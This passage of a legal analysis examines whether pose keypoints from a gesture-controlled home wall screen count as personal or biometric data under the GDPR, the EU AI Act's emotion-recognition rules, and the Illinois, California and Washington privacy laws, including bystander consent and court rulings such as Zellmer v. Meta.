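| What arrives with the poses? | An account, device code or profile name | No label that links one clip to another |
| How much movement does the recipient have? | Months of evenings | One short gesture |
| Could the recipient get reference recordings? | Yes, from its own records or another company | No realistic source exists |
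| How many people could it be? | The members of one household | People from thousands of homes, mixed together |
| Where could the data go next? | To someone who can identify people | Nowhere, because of effective technical limits |

The last question matters because the EDPB says data becomes personal for a company that is reasonably likely to pass it to someone who can identify the people in it.

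Under the guidelines, a dataset is anonymous only if the risk of identification is insignificant for each person in it. MIRAGE leaves some people far easier to identify than others, so its output would probably fail that test. Under the same guidelines, controllers should not call data "anonymous" if people are still identifiable.

Even if the keypoints were truly anonymous, some legal duties would remain, because the camera has to process video of people to produce them. The GDPR covers that step, and a company can be a controller without having access to the data. The camera's maker might therefore owe duties for processing that happens entirely inside the camera. Discarding each frame immediately would help the maker justify that processing, because it reduces the effect on the people in view.

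### The proposed change to the definition

According to Millendorf in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to add three sentences to the GDPR's definition of personal data. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that could not itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. This would have made it easier for a provider that receives only keypoints to argue that they are not personal data.

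The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in February 2026, according to GRC Report's *EU Data Watchdogs Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed it from a draft the same month. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the negotiating position the Council agreed in October keeps the current definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. The Council must still negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, so the change could return. Dropping it would not undo the SRB ruling, which interprets the current definition.

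The package's provisions on AI training matter more for video. *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Council's text recognises legitimate interest as a legal basis for training AI and removes an unconditional right to object that the Commission had proposed. A visitor who appeared in training footage could still object, but the company could in some circumstances keep using the footage.

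### When reading gestures becomes emotion recognition

The EU's AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Its definition of biometric data is broader than the GDPR's because the data need not be able to identify someone uniquely. The definition covers behaviour as well as physical features, so a maker could not avoid the rules simply by replacing video with keypoints.

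The Act's introductory text excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions, gestures and movements from emotion recognition, unless the system uses them to infer emotions. Without this exclusion, "intentions" might be read literally to include wanting to skip a song. Pausing the music when a resident raises a palm is therefore not emotion recognition, but choosing sad songs because a resident is slumped on the sofa would be. Detecting physical states such as pain or tiredness does not count as emotion recognition.

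Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act does not ban it in other settings, such as a private living room, but classes it as high-risk. Platt and colleagues' lecture-hall system would risk breaking the ban in the EU if it labelled students as bored or frustrated, even though its language model receives no video.

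### Visitors and consent

The GDPR exempts people who process data for purely personal or household purposes. This probably covers the flatmates when they use the screen at home, but the EDPB's *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) says that it does not cover the companies that supply the device or the AI. Those companies also should not rely on users to tell other people about the processing. The statement concerns glasses, but the same reasoning would apply to the wall screen, so its maker could not meet its duty to inform the visiting friend by telling the flatmates to mention the camera.

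The flatmates could lose their exemption if the maker trained AI on the footage. The Hamburg regulator argues that a wearer of Meta's glasses loses the exemption once AI training is turned on, because the data no longer stays within the wearer's private life. In its view, the wearer and Meta share responsibility for bystanders' data, and neither consent nor legitimate interest can realistically justify the training. This is one regulator's position, and PPC Land notes that a German court has allowed Meta to train on public posts by its registered users.

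Consent also requires people to know about the recording before it starts, and a small light is poor notice. Soares reports that 61% of adults in a survey by the German campaign group HateAid did not recognise the light on smart glasses as a recording signal. The EDPB recommends bright lights, sounds or voice cues, according to Telecompaper's *EU privacy board calls for smart glasses to make clear sign*. A fixed screen could also carry a permanent sign, which would be easier to notice than a light on someone's glasses.

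Sending only pose data would make legitimate interest easier to argue, because the upload would reveal less about the friend. But if the friend was identifiable, the maker would still have to make that argument and inform the friend.

Regulators differ on camera glasses. The Dutch regulator advised consumers in November 2026 to hold off buying them for general use, while Latvia's says that recording in public with them is not prohibited, according to Noerr's *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces*. Dutch groups have asked an Amsterdam court to halt sales of Meta's glasses and bar Meta from training AI on recordings of people in the Netherlands. Soares reports that a ruling is due by December 24.

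These statements mainly concern cameras, but the EDPS's *Extended reality* lists tracking of the hands, elbows and knees in virtual reality under intensive data collection and profiling. This suggests that the EDPS would not consider a stream of keypoints harmless just because it contains no pictures.

### Illinois, California and Washington

American state laws differ on whether body movement counts as biometric data at all.

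| Law | What it covers | Does it name gait? | Would pose data count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act | Eye scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and a "scan of hand or face geometry" | No | Hand landmarks might; body keypoints alone probably would not |
| California Consumer Privacy Act | Physical or behavioural characteristics that a business uses, or intends to use, to establish identity | Yes | Yes, if the business uses it, or intends to use it, to identify people |
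| Washington My Health My Data Act | Data from measuring such characteristics that identifies a consumer, alone or combined with other data | Yes | Yes, if it identifies the person |

The California and Washington laws mention gait patterns that contain identifying information, which fits a record of someone walking past the screen better than a single sweep gesture from the sofa. Even if the keypoints were not biometric, a business covered by the California law would have legal duties for data it could reasonably link to a household, such as keypoints stored under the flat's account.

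Washington also has an older biometric law, from 2017, which excludes video and data generated from video. Pose data from a camera therefore falls outside that law but may fall under the newer one. The newer law requires consent unless the company needs the data to provide something the consumer requested. That exception could cover a resident's gesture more easily than the movements of a guest who requested nothing.

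The U.S. Federal Trade Commission polices unfair and deceptive business practices. In a 2023 policy statement, it counted characteristic movements and gestures, including gait, as biometric information when they relate to an identifiable person. A gesture-system maker that falsely advertised its pose data as anonymous could face a deception claim.

Illinois requires a company to give written notice and get a signed release, which can be electronic, before it collects a biometric identifier. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. The law also defines biometric information, which is data based on an identifier and used to identify someone (Troutman Pepper, 2022).

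Switching from video to hand landmarks could increase the maker's legal risk in Illinois. The state's biometric privacy law excludes photographs, but courts have let people sue over face measurements taken from them. A file with the positions of 21 points on a hand looks more like a scan of hand geometry than an unmeasured video frame does. A screen that uploaded only the positions of shoulders, elbows and wrists would carry less risk, but Google's Pose Landmarker also marks points on the face and hands.

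Court rulings about faces give some guidance on how judges might treat hand and body tracking. *Augmented Reality Filters May Violate Privacy Law* (2024), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, discusses Hartman v. Meta, a case about filters that add effects such as bunny ears to people in videos. Like the wall screen, the filters locate parts of the body without needing to know whose they are. But the case concerns face geometry, so it does not settle how the law treats hands or bodies. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Old Laws & New Tech* describes considerable debate about what privacy laws cover when headsets track people's hands and posture.

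A 2024 federal appeals ruling, Zellmer v. Meta, helps companies that have no reference recordings. Facebook had turned faces in uploaded photos into strings of numbers to compare them with its users' faces. A man who did not use Facebook sued because his friends had uploaded photos of him. The court rejected his claim under the Illinois law because, on the evidence before it, those numbers could not identify him. The maker could argue the same about the visiting friend's hand landmarks, but that would be harder to argue about residents with named profiles. Illinois state courts do not have to follow the ruling.

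Where the processing happens also matters. In Barnett v. Apple (2022), an Illinois appeals court held that Apple did not collect the fingerprint and face data that stayed on customers' devices. The wall screen's maker could rely on that reasoning if the screen recognised gestures itself and uploaded only the command, but not if it uploaded the hand landmarks.
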